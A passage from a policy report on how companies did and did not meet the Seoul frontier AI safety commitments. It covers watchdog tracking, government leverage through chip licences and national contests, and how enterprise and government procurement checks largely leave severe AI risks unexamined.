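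The three leading developers did not need the Seoul summit to prompt them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already written their frameworks, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju presented the summit's commitments as a way to spread practices like OpenAI's. Microsoft had worked on responsible AI since 2016, according to its vice chair, Brad Smith, but it has stated that its framework for severe risks began with the Seoul commitments.

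METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, just after the deadline, and the same twelve in December. AI models improved a great deal over those nine months, so if growing danger moved companies to publish, at least one of the signatories without a framework should have published one. The deadline seems to have mattered more than the danger, at least for companies that had not published on their own initiative.

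The summit deadline may have affected only the publication date for several companies, because a framework takes months to write and they may have been working on one anyway. This is plausible for a large company with an existing safety team, such as Meta, but less convincing for Cohere, which doubted that its models posed severe risks at all.

### The companies that published nothing

If any of the six signatories missing from METR's December list have published a framework since, it came at least ten months late. Three of the six had issued warm statements in May 2024. In a statement that the UK government printed under the name of Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman, the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, said it was imperative to develop robust safety measures. Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation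 Institute said that trustworthiness and safety had to stay at the core of the technology.

Zhipu and the institute are also the two companies that the UK government had put at the top of its announcement. Their signatures alone had helped the hosts show that the agreement reached beyond the West. Mistral, a French national champion, missed the deadline, which fell at the Paris summit.

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. One possible reason is that the American group includes most of the largest companies, which have more staff to write such documents and more to lose from bad press. Another is that English-speaking journalists and campaigners watch American companies more closely.

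None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. They may reasonably have cared more about promises made at home than about one made to the British and South Korean governments. METR points readers to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul ones. But a company's home government doesn't fully explain whether it published, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both from the United Arab Emirates and only G42 did.

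The missing companies don't seem to have lost their place in the industry, although outsiders have continued to rate them poorly. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last in its safety index, with a failing grade. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed, also failed. So did xAI, which had published a framework, so publishing one isn't enough to earn a good grade.

### Who checked

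The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog organisation, made the most direct check on the Seoul promise. It released its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. The tracker compared what the original sixteen signatories had made public with each component of their promise, and gave the companies letter grades.

Ten of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Meta had published a framework by then, so the tracker was counting gaps in published frameworks as well as missing ones. Six companies received an F. METR also lists six original signatories with no framework or only a substitute, though these may not be the same companies.

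Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. By the tracker's count, six companies had met every component, so a company could do everything it promised, at least on paper, and still get no more than a B-. Much of the problem was the thresholds, which The Midas Project found vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

The grades are one advocacy group's judgement, and another group might have graded more generously. Whether a company published a framework is much less open to dispute, and METR's separate list broadly supports the tracker on this. Both relied on public documents, so they were better at showing that a framework was missing than that it lacked substance.

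Jimmy Pham, who managed the project, said that governments and civil society had to make sure companies didn't benefit from the reputation that came with a promise they had not kept. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gave the results a wider audience by mentioning the tracker in its account of the commitments in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Civil society did its part, but neither The Midas Project nor METR could withdraw an invitation or take a name off the list.

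The British government's official page for the commitments lists the companies that agreed to them but does not record which ones published a framework. The government could easily have added that information. If either host government ever reprimanded a company for failing to publish, it did not do so on the page that first credited the company for agreeing.

Of the four later signatories, Magic already had a framework and NVIDIA soon produced one, but MiniMax and 01.AI did not. The government listed both companies only days before the deadline, without waiting to see a framework, which suggests that its priority was the number of signatories.

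Governments also lacked a common standard to judge the documents against. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, from the law firm Freshfields, reports that 27 countries and the European Union agreed at Seoul to work together to identify the level at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks. Shared thresholds would have let officials say whether a company's threshold was too high, but companies were still setting their own when the frameworks came out.

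### Paris changes the subject

The Paris summit was supposed to give companies a reason to meet the deadline, but by then Sunak's government had lost office and South Korea's parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol. The subject had changed too, with France calling its event the AI Action Summit, whereas the one at Bletchley had been the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's closing statement from Seoul, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, had presented the French meeting as a chance to discuss how the world could realise AI's benefits.

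The British government was also in a poor position to lead a review of companies' promises in Paris. Both it and the United States declined to endorse the summit's declaration, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026) describes the summit series as a gradual move, through Seoul and Paris, away from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley.

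This change probably reduced the scrutiny of missing frameworks, since a host focused on investment or public benefit has little to gain from embarrassing its guests over severe risks. But it came too late to affect most of the documents. Companies had to start writing them well before February 2025, while they could not be sure how much attention their promises would get at the summit. That uncertainty can make a deadline work once, but the next deadline would be less effective because companies have now seen what happens to those that miss it.

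### Promises that asked for less

Fourteen companies signed a second agreement, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, on 22 May 2024, the day after the hosts announced the Seoul commitments. Cisco joined in August. Six of the signatories were South Korean, including Naver, Samsung and the internet company Kakao. Eight of the fourteen, including Cohere and Microsoft, had also signed the Seoul commitments.

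The pledge covers more subjects but demands much less. As reproduced in ["The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024)], it commits companies to internal risk management, safety research and cooperation with the new safety institutes. Companies also promise to support small businesses, train workers and serve vulnerable groups. The words "where appropriate" qualify the passages on evaluating models, considering outside evaluations and marking AI-generated content. The pledge does not require any company to publish a framework, set a threshold or hold back a dangerous model, and it sets no deadlines.

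Companies that joined the Seoul Business Pledge could appear with ministers without promising a safety framework. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the pledge alongside company representatives, and the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, spoke about safety as a condition of lasting success in the global market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*.

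None of the seven companies that joined only the business pledge appears among METR's twelve publishers. This fits the view that the explicit promise and the deadline led companies to publish, but it is weak evidence because Adobe, Salesforce and Cisco mainly sell software or equipment and had less reason to write about severe risks. LG AI Research and the Korean telecoms companies are more similar to Naver, so they make the comparison a little more informative.

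India's summit in February 2026 moved further from the Seoul model. On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary agreement between leading global developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam and Soket. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists two core commitments. The first is to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on matters such as jobs. The second is to evaluate models in more languages and local contexts (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026).

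Both commitments are worthwhile. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in Hindi, so multilingual evaluation could also help with severe risks. But neither concerns capability thresholds or the conditions for withholding a model. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) finds that the global agenda has moved from AI safety towards the spread and adoption of the technology.

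The host's interest in the announcement had changed little. Vaishnaw said the initiative put India at the forefront of a view of AI governance led by the Global South, just as Donelan had spoken of British leadership. The rewards for companies had, if anything, grown. DGA Group counted more than 20 heads of government and over 100 senior executives at the event, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi posed for a group photograph with the heads of AI companies. The organisers did not tie these rewards to any new promise about severe risks, so a follower developer seeking summit standing now has little reason to improve its framework.

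The next summit could restore that link. President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland will host it in Geneva in 2027. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that it will focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, and that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The announcements include no plan to review the Seoul promises. The hosts could easily organise a review by asking each signatory for its current framework and latest test results and publishing the replies. The Emirates would have a particular reason to be careful about such a review, because one of its two signatories had published nothing by December 2025.

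### What the deadline left behind

There is still a good case for the deadline. Without it, several developers behind the frontier would probably have written nothing about severe risks, since no law required them to and their customers were worried about other things. Even a thin document gives outsiders something to compare and criticise. The Midas Project, for example, could mark Meta down for missing components only because Meta had published a framework.

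Companies may also revise a framework after publishing it. In March 2025 METR found no accountability measures in xAI's draft and no conditions for halting a release. By December it found both in the updated version, but it no longer counted xAI among the companies that say how often they will run tests. Critics could see what had improved and what had worsened because xAI had published its earlier draft.

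Supporters of the Seoul commitments hoped from the start that law would follow. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in May 2024 that they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. That hope has been partly met. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU Code of Practice calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* predicts that the frameworks will become more important as legislation draws on them.

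Lawmakers may not have needed the documents written for the Paris deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already supplied detailed examples, and a law could have built on those alone. The later frameworks probably helped politically, because once companies as different as Amazon, Cohere and G42 had each written one, developers could less easily argue that a legal duty to do so was impractical.

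Companies can withdraw commitments they made voluntarily. The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These companies have the fullest frameworks, and no summit has set a second deadline for them or anyone else to account for their promises. The California law goes further than the summits did, because a developer it covers must also implement its framework and comply with it.

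## Ties to governments, from chip licences to national champions

The Seoul hosts had little left to withhold once they had announced the signatories. A government that controls something a company needs, such as chips or public money, is in a stronger position because it can set conditions, inspect the company before granting the benefit, and withdraw the benefit later. G42, Naver and Mistral each had such a government to please, but Naver published its promised framework early, G42 published just before the Paris summit, and Mistral missed the deadline.

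### G42 and the American chips

G42 is the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national-security adviser and its president's brother, controls it. The company builds large data centres and wants to fill them with Nvidia's chips, which for years it could import only with a licence from the US Commerce Department. American officials worried that China would end up getting the chips or using their computing power.

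Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* cites a New York Times report that the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal. It also quotes an analyst who had no doubt that the aim was to keep out Chinese investment. G42 was therefore already working to earn American trust when it signed the Seoul commitments.

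Microsoft (2024) announced the investment together with a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft also consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress and adapted the text to their suggestions. According to Microsoft's later account of its spending in the Emirates, the agreement holds both companies to US standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on who their customers are. The account does not mention capability thresholds or tests for severe risk.

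The United States approved the chips in stages, first for Microsoft's data centres and later for G42's own. The table draws on Microsoft's account, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* and a new export rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

| When | Recipient | Quantity | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips | Cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions |
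| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Updated technology safeguards |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a far more powerful chip | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | Permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise |

G42's safety framework seems to have had little influence on these decisions. The company published it in February 2025, but its licences were still unresolved that October, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported. The United States had just approved chips for the Emirates, but only for American companies, and only after the Emirates agreed to invest in the United States in return. G42 was relying on its protections against the diversion of chips to China to persuade the Commerce Department.

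When the department approved G42's purchase in November, it approved the same quantity for Humain, a Saudi company, on the same stated conditions. Humain had not signed the Seoul commitments and was not among the twelve companies on METR's list of publishers, which suggests that a safety framework was not a requirement. The rule of July 2026 also lets eight American companies receive chips in the Emirates without a licence. They include Apple and Oracle, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, but not Anthropic, which published the first framework. The choice of companies probably reflects which ones have commercial plans in the Emirates.

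The detailed conditions of the November licences are not public, so one could conceivably have concerned the framework. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising the conditions as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. The two sides' public statements are almost entirely about security. When G42 (2025) welcomed the approval, it pointed to its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls on the chips that is separate from the safety framework. G42 says the environment includes access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and measures to keep regulated computing apart from the rest.

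In February 2026 G42 went further and announced that it planned to use cryptography to track how customers use its regulated clusters. It had volunteered for more inspection than the Seoul commitments require of any company. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee the day after the announcement. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was improperly accessing the clusters.

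### An ally's reward

The July 2026 rule removed the need for individual licences. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing the Emirates' export controls, trade and investment, and help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began that February. According to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, the Emirates became the only member of their new export group that is outside the multilateral export control regimes.

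Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the Emirates carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials had asked for better access to chips since the Biden years, and they had more success when they lobbied the White House again after the war began. Industry analysts thought the greater access could be worth billions of dollars.

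Critics suspected a different motive. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others had agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to giving G42 unrestricted access to chips because of that stake and reported concerns about diversion to China. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Neither account involves a safety framework covering biological weapons and cyberattacks.

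G42's permission also depends on who owns it. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval to keep their status. People familiar with the discussions say G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors. Other companies in the Emirates can apply to join the approved list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security assistant. The only test stated in the Federal Register text is a case-by-case assessment of US national security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant has complied with the rules before.

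The Commerce Department would learn nothing about what G42's models can do from a change of shareholders, and it might not learn much about security either. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that being a good partner against Iran did not show an ability to keep a data centre secure.

### The outside reviews G42 promised

In its framework, G42 promises a yearly check by outsiders, a commitment that many other frameworks lack. G42 (2025) highlighted independent audits and a new governance board in its press release. According to its summary, the company planned to set up its governance and define dangerous capabilities in the first six months, then expand red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, in the next six.

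Eight months after G42 published its safety framework, its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) still put external audits in the future: "we will conduct annual external governance audits". The report describes committees, risk assessments and a register of all the models G42 is developing. One committee can halt a project that poses unacceptable risks. The executive council that oversees the system had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had done little so far. External auditing is one of 23 initiatives that G42 lists at different stages.

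The report contains evidence of real work, though mostly on other subjects. G42 says that 92% of its full-time staff have completed basic training on AI risks, ethics and EU law. Its AraGen benchmark scores Arabic-language models on qualities such as correctness and harmlessness, and another benchmark, MEDIC, tests models for clinical use. But the report gives no results from testing whether a G42 model could help with a biological or cyber attack. It also says the framework includes a threshold for autonomous decision-making, although the framework itself concentrates on biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

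No outside review appeared in the first year. In February 2026 G42's *Publications* page listed the framework, the transparency report and two items about the workforce. G42 may have commissioned a review and kept it private, but that would have given up most of the credibility a review could bring. During the same year, the company was designing a system to let American officials monitor its chips.

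SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates safety frameworks, later scored G42's highly compared with most others. SaferAI had also helped to write it, as had METR, according to G42. The high score may still be right, since expert advice should improve a framework, but it is weaker evidence than the same score from an outsider because SaferAI was partly rating its own work. Neither organisation's help could show whether G42 would follow the finished framework.

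The framework may still have helped G42 indirectly in Washington. The company presented it at the Paris summit and describes it as proof that its principles translate into practice. A company accused of being too close to China has good reason to sign a Western safety agreement alongside Google and Microsoft. If G42 had more at stake in Washington than the Technology Innovation Institute, the other signatory from the Emirates, that could also help explain why G42 published a framework and the institute did not. But any such benefit would have come from signing the agreement and publishing the framework, because no American official is on record asking about the audits.

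### Naver and the Korean contest

South Korea, Naver's home country, co-hosted the summit where the company promised to publish a safety framework. Naver published it about a month later, in June 2024, eight months before the deadline for most signatories. South Korea could show that a local company was among the first to deliver, and Naver could present itself as a leader in safety at home. The pressure to publish cannot have been severe, however, since Samsung, a much larger Korean company, took until the following year.

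A reputation for safety could also have helped Naver abroad. The company has promoted "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres that a country controls itself, to partners in Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Governments that buy such systems usually want them to handle the national language well and keep data in the country. A safety framework might reassure these governments that Naver is a respectable supplier, but whether it tests its models for help with weapons has little to do with why they buy.

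In 2025 the Korean government began to offer companies more valuable support, through a science ministry contest to develop home-grown foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. That August the ministry chose five teams, including one led by Naver's cloud business, and offered them support such as advanced chips and data. It planned to eliminate teams as the contest went on.

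In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry gave 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user views. Severe risk was not a separate criterion, though the experts could have considered safety. A model also had to be genuinely Korean, and the ministry ruled that Naver's did not meet its standard of independence. The model processed images with a component from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and used the weights Alibaba had trained. Naver accepted the decision and did not compete for the extra place that the ministry then opened.

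The ministry examined how Naver had built its model instead of relying on the company's account, and it was willing to remove one of the country's best-known technology companies from the contest. In such a close inspection, the ministry could have examined what the models were able to do in the wrong hands. But the contest was meant to reduce South Korea's dependence on foreign AI, so the ministry was more interested in where the models' components came from.

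Naver's framework neither prevented its elimination from the contest nor contributed to it. Six months later, when it no longer had a place in the contest to lose, Naver reduced the framework's duties on severe risk. The timing doesn't prove that the two events were connected. But if the ministry had made regular tests for severe risk a condition of its support, the companies still in the contest would have had a strong reason to keep promises to run them.

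### Mistral and its French supporters

Mistral, a French company, missed a deadline set for the Paris summit, and the French government does not appear to have penalised it. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron encouraged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the forces access to Mistral's models.

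France could have withheld praise, contracts and help with new data centres from Mistral, but it also needed the company. Mistral was the best evidence that Europe could build its own large models, and criticising it over a missing safety framework would have spoiled the main message of the event France was hosting. When a government has only one national champion, that company has some power over the government too. The United States could refuse G42 for months with little harm to itself, but France had no alternative to Mistral.

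Investors did not seem to mind either. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture advanced chips, led a funding round in September 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. The main harm has been to Mistral's reputation among people who follow AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which ranked Mistral last in July 2026, noted that the European Union leads in safety regulation but its top AI company did poorly.

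Mistral has shown since the Paris summit that it can publish careful work on the effects of its models. In July 2025 it released a study of the environmental impact of Mistral Large 2, from training to everyday use, done with a consultancy and ADEME, the French environment agency, and reviewed by outside specialists. But it had no equivalent for severe risk when METR updated its list of safety frameworks in December 2025. Mistral has also signed the EU Code of Practice, which asks providers of the most capable models for a safety framework, so the EU may eventually obtain one even though the French government did not insist on it.

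Mistral may have judged that its models were too weak to need a framework. Cohere took a similar view of its own models but still published one, so low risk does not fully explain why Mistral didn't. Canada had also supported Cohere as a national champion. The companies may have differed in how they saw their customers, or in how much their managers disliked paperwork.

### What governments chose to ask for

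A government that can withhold a specific benefit can demand more of a company than a summit audience can. G42 accepted a binding security agreement, offered to track its computing and planned to change its owners. Naver lost its place because of one component of a model. The Seoul signatories faced no comparable pressure.

In the earlier model, the reward B is then enormous and the chance of a check, q, is high, so the company does the work. But q has to be measured separately for each kind of work. An official who inspects G42's chips would probably notice a missing access control, but almost certainly not a missing test for biological weapons. G42 therefore has a strong incentive to secure the chips but little reason to run the test.

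A benefit that a government has to renew, unlike summit praise, could also hold a company to its promises about future models. G42's permission expires in April 2027. If the Commerce Department asked to see the promised outside review before extending the permission, G42 would probably produce one quickly, because an audit costs very little compared with the value of the chips.

The strongest reply is that these governments do protect the public from severe risks, though they call it something else. This is partly true. Guards and access controls that prevent chip theft also make it harder to steal a model's weights. Checks on customers could reveal a hostile group trying to train a dangerous model on a G42 cluster. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes another American scheme, begun under the Biden administration, that approves data-centre operators in advance if they meet rigorous compliance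 measures. A similar scheme could easily include tests of models.

The overlap is only partial, however. A perfectly secure data centre does not limit what a model tells its ordinary users, or protect a model once a company has released its weights, as G42 has done with models in its Jais family. The conditions also reflect each government's interests. The US government wanted to know who would use American chips, the South Korean government wanted to know whether a model was Korean, and the French government wanted a French company to succeed.

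Governments may have good reasons for these priorities. American officials see the diversion of chips to a rival state as a present danger and a severe accident with a trailing company's model as a remote one. A government that makes too many demands may also get less of what it wants most. Washington was already asking the Emirates for investment, distance from China and help in a war, and a demand for tests of G42's models would have competed with those requests.

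## What enterprise and government customers check before they buy

Customers inspect AI suppliers more thoroughly than summit hosts inspected the Seoul signatories, but they mostly look for risks to themselves. Their checks, known as procurement due diligence, usually rely on a questionnaire, a certificate, an audit report or a contract term. Cohere sells to businesses and governments, so it has to pass these checks to win customers. If those customers asked for evidence about severe risk, Cohere would have a stronger reason to produce it than any summit has provided.

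### From questionnaire to contract

A bank considering a customer-service chatbot built on the supplier's own language model could begin with FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024). Financial firms share information about cyber threats through FS-ISAC, and staff from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Mastercard contributed to the guide.

A risk manager at the bank first rates the project from 1 to 3 on five points: the intended use, how closely the tool is tied into the business, confidential data, business resilience and potential exposure. The highest rating determines how many questions the supplier has to answer. A chatbot that writes to customers requires level 3, which has the most questions. All five points concern the bank's own use of the model, so only experimenting with the same model would require only level 1, even if the model could guide somebody through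 making a biological weapon.

The supplier then answers questions in seven categories: general information, data privacy, model training and validation, information security, technical integration, the supplier's own suppliers, and legal compliance. None is about severe risk, though the bank can add questions of its own. The answers don't produce a risk rating, so the risk manager has to judge them by the bank's usual methods. The workbook copies them into a final report, which the bank can save as a PDF to record what it knew at the time. A bank could follow the whole guide without testing the model.

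Suppliers get many such requests, and a standard form lets them answer once for many customers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that sets security standards for cloud computing, publishes one such form, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). A typical question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and suppliers can justify their answers and provide evidence. The questionnaire has 320 questions, based on 247 controls in 18 subject areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

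Thirteen of the controls concern model security. The Cloud Security Alliance lists threats such as poisoned training data, unauthorised access and theft of the weights. Like the security rules for G42's chips, these controls guard against attackers much more than against harm the model itself could do to the public.

A supplier can obtain the Cloud Security Alliance's lowest level of recognition, a self-assessment, by submitting its completed form to the alliance's public registry, as *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) explains. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describes how auditors can look much further. To check how a company develops its models, an auditor obtains a full list of them and compares it with the training logs to make sure that none are missing. The auditor then picks a sample and confirms that each model in it went through adversarial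 testing, privacy evaluations and bias assessments before release.

This would expose a company whose engineers ignored a good document written by its policy team. Under the guidelines, auditors should also verify that adversarial testing covers misuse. A conscientious auditor could therefore ask whether anyone had tested whether the model would help with weapons, but another might accept a test for offensive language.

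Auditors also collect other auditors' reports and certificates. A SOC 2 Type II report is an accountant's assessment of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's compliance with a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The standard comes closer to addressing severe risk than most customer checks, because it requires a company to consider what its AI systems could do to society as well as to individuals. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the certifier checks that it has a working process. A company could probably earn the certificate without setting a capability threshold for any weapon.

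Finally, the bank's lawyers decide which of the supplier's answers become obligations. A supplier that describes its testing in a questionnaire is not usually obliged to continue it unless the contract says so. Software contracts commonly cover confidentiality, notice of security breaches and the hours a service must be available, because customers soon notice failures in these areas.

### What public buyers put in their contracts

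Government contracts are easier to study because many agencies publish their terms. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets the basic requirements for US agencies that buy large language models. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the memorandum to carry out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

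The memorandum requires agencies to ask the supplier for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a model card or similar summary of the product. A general email inbox is enough for the reports. Model cards often describe known risks and test scores, so a developer that had tested for dangerous abilities could include the results there, but the memorandum does not require agencies to request them.

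An agency planning a more sensitive use can ask for further details, including how the supplier has searched for bias, what its safety filters block, and whether it changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. The agency should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that it can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a breach. None of this is compulsory for models under a free, open-source licence, but agencies should still check them before use. Cohere's Command A+ appears to qualify for this exemption.

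The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* turned the memorandum into a contract clause in May 2026. An office that wants an AI system must assess the system's effects on privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity before asking for bids. The contractor must then test periodically for bias, document known risks and confirm every year that the system still complies. On request, it must also describe any red-teaming it did before release. If the contractor fails to correct a breach, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure for other agencies to see when they choose contractors.

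These penalties are serious and backed by regular evidence, so both q and L in the earlier model would be high, at least for bias. But the clause doesn't cover whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, even though it also applies to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The administration has the expertise to assess this danger and has worked with Anthropic on tests for it. That work took place under a separate partnership, so other suppliers don't have to pass such tests to win a contract.

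A newer clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors may not train models on government data without permission, must keep it separate from other customers' data, and must report security incidents within 72 hours.

The clause also lets officials assess the model themselves for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. They can suspend its use at any time. An official could therefore run a published test of dangerous biological knowledge and act on the result. Of all these documents, this clause gives buyers the best opportunity to check for severe risks, but it doesn't require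 officials to test the model, so they may never do so.

GSA narrowed the clause after objections from industry. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause now applies only when the language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Subcontractors take on duties only if they handle that data. Bruce Andrews of NVIDIA had argued over the summer that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", FedScoop reported.

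His principle makes sense for protecting data, but severe risk comes from what the model can do. A developer that never touches government data may have no direct obligations to the government, even though it knows the most about the model's abilities. The main contractor has to vet its subcontractors, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says it can use the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audit or certification papers to show that it did. A subcontractor may therefore be able to reuse documents it prepared for other customers.

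Britain's Procurement Policy Note 017, from 2025, gives public bodies basic sample questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether the service on offer includes AI. The answers help a buyer decide where to look more closely, but the buyer learns very little from them about how dangerous a model is.

The table compares the five instruments by the subjects they cover directly.

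| Instrument | Data | Security | Bias | Availability | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No subject area of its own |
| FS-ISAC guide | Yes | Yes | No category of its own | Yes, when the bank rates the project | No |
| White House memorandum | If the supplier provides a data card | No | Yes | No | Only if the model card mentions it |
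| Energy Department clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only through general terms on risks and red-teaming |
| GSA clause | Yes | Yes | If officials test for it | After a security incident | If officials test for it |

Four of the five directly cover data and security, three cover bias and two cover availability. None covers severe risk separately. A buyer could raise it under nearly all of them, but a supplier with nothing to show on severe risk would probably get through most purchasing reviews without difficulty.

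### Cohere's framework as a sales document

Cohere's safety framework seems written more for these buyers than for the governments that hosted the Seoul summit. Cohere began its announcement of the framework with the importance of data privacy and security to business customers. It mentioned Seoul in the next paragraph, as one of several industry commitments.

Cohere's framework defines safety from the customer's side. Cohere says businesses consider a model safe when it does not produce harmful answers and nobody can breach its systems or data. The company says it aligns its security programme with SOC 2 Type II and publishes results from BOLD, a test for bias in generated text. It also points to an online Trust Center with details of its security and compliance, and helps customers run extra tests before they launch a product.

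Cohere's framework ranks dangers by the same logic. Cohere rates a discriminatory summary of a job application as high in both likelihood and severity, and insecure computer code as medium to high in both. Either could get a customer sued or expose its data. This order is defensible for a company that sells office tools, since both harms already happen, but it also means the framework is most detailed about the harms that could hurt customers most.

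Customers' demand for privacy can make severe risks harder to control. Many want to run Cohere's models in an environment where Cohere cannot see their data. Where Cohere can see how people use its models, it watches for malicious requests and cuts off abusive accounts. In a private deployment, it has to rely on the customer to do the monitoring, so it would not notice if, for example, a bank employee used the model dangerously.

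Refusals create a similar conflict. Cohere tries to minimise "over-refusal", where a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. One good reason is that a model might otherwise decline more often to summarise CVs in languages other than English. But a drug company asks many questions about biology that a cautious model might refuse to answer, and it could switch to a less cautious supplier. Stricter limits on dangerous biology would therefore have a commercial cost, even if they worked well.

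Cohere also uses the framework to sell to governments. It offers the framework on the website of Carahsoft, a reseller to public agencies, as a white paper "specifically designed for public sector deployment". The document is at least as much about private businesses. Cohere could use the same document to keep a summit promise, reassure a bank and introduce itself to a federal agency.

Cohere gives its safety framework to buyers, so it presumably doesn't expect the lack of catastrophic-risk thresholds to put them off. If it feared hard questions about biological weapons, it would have either done more work on the subject or left the passage out.

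### What a FedRAMP assessor looks for

Cohere's customers have held its security to a much tougher standard. In May 2026, Cohere announced that it had reached the High level of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Second Front (2026), the company that helped it, claimed that Cohere was the first independent developer of language models to reach that level.

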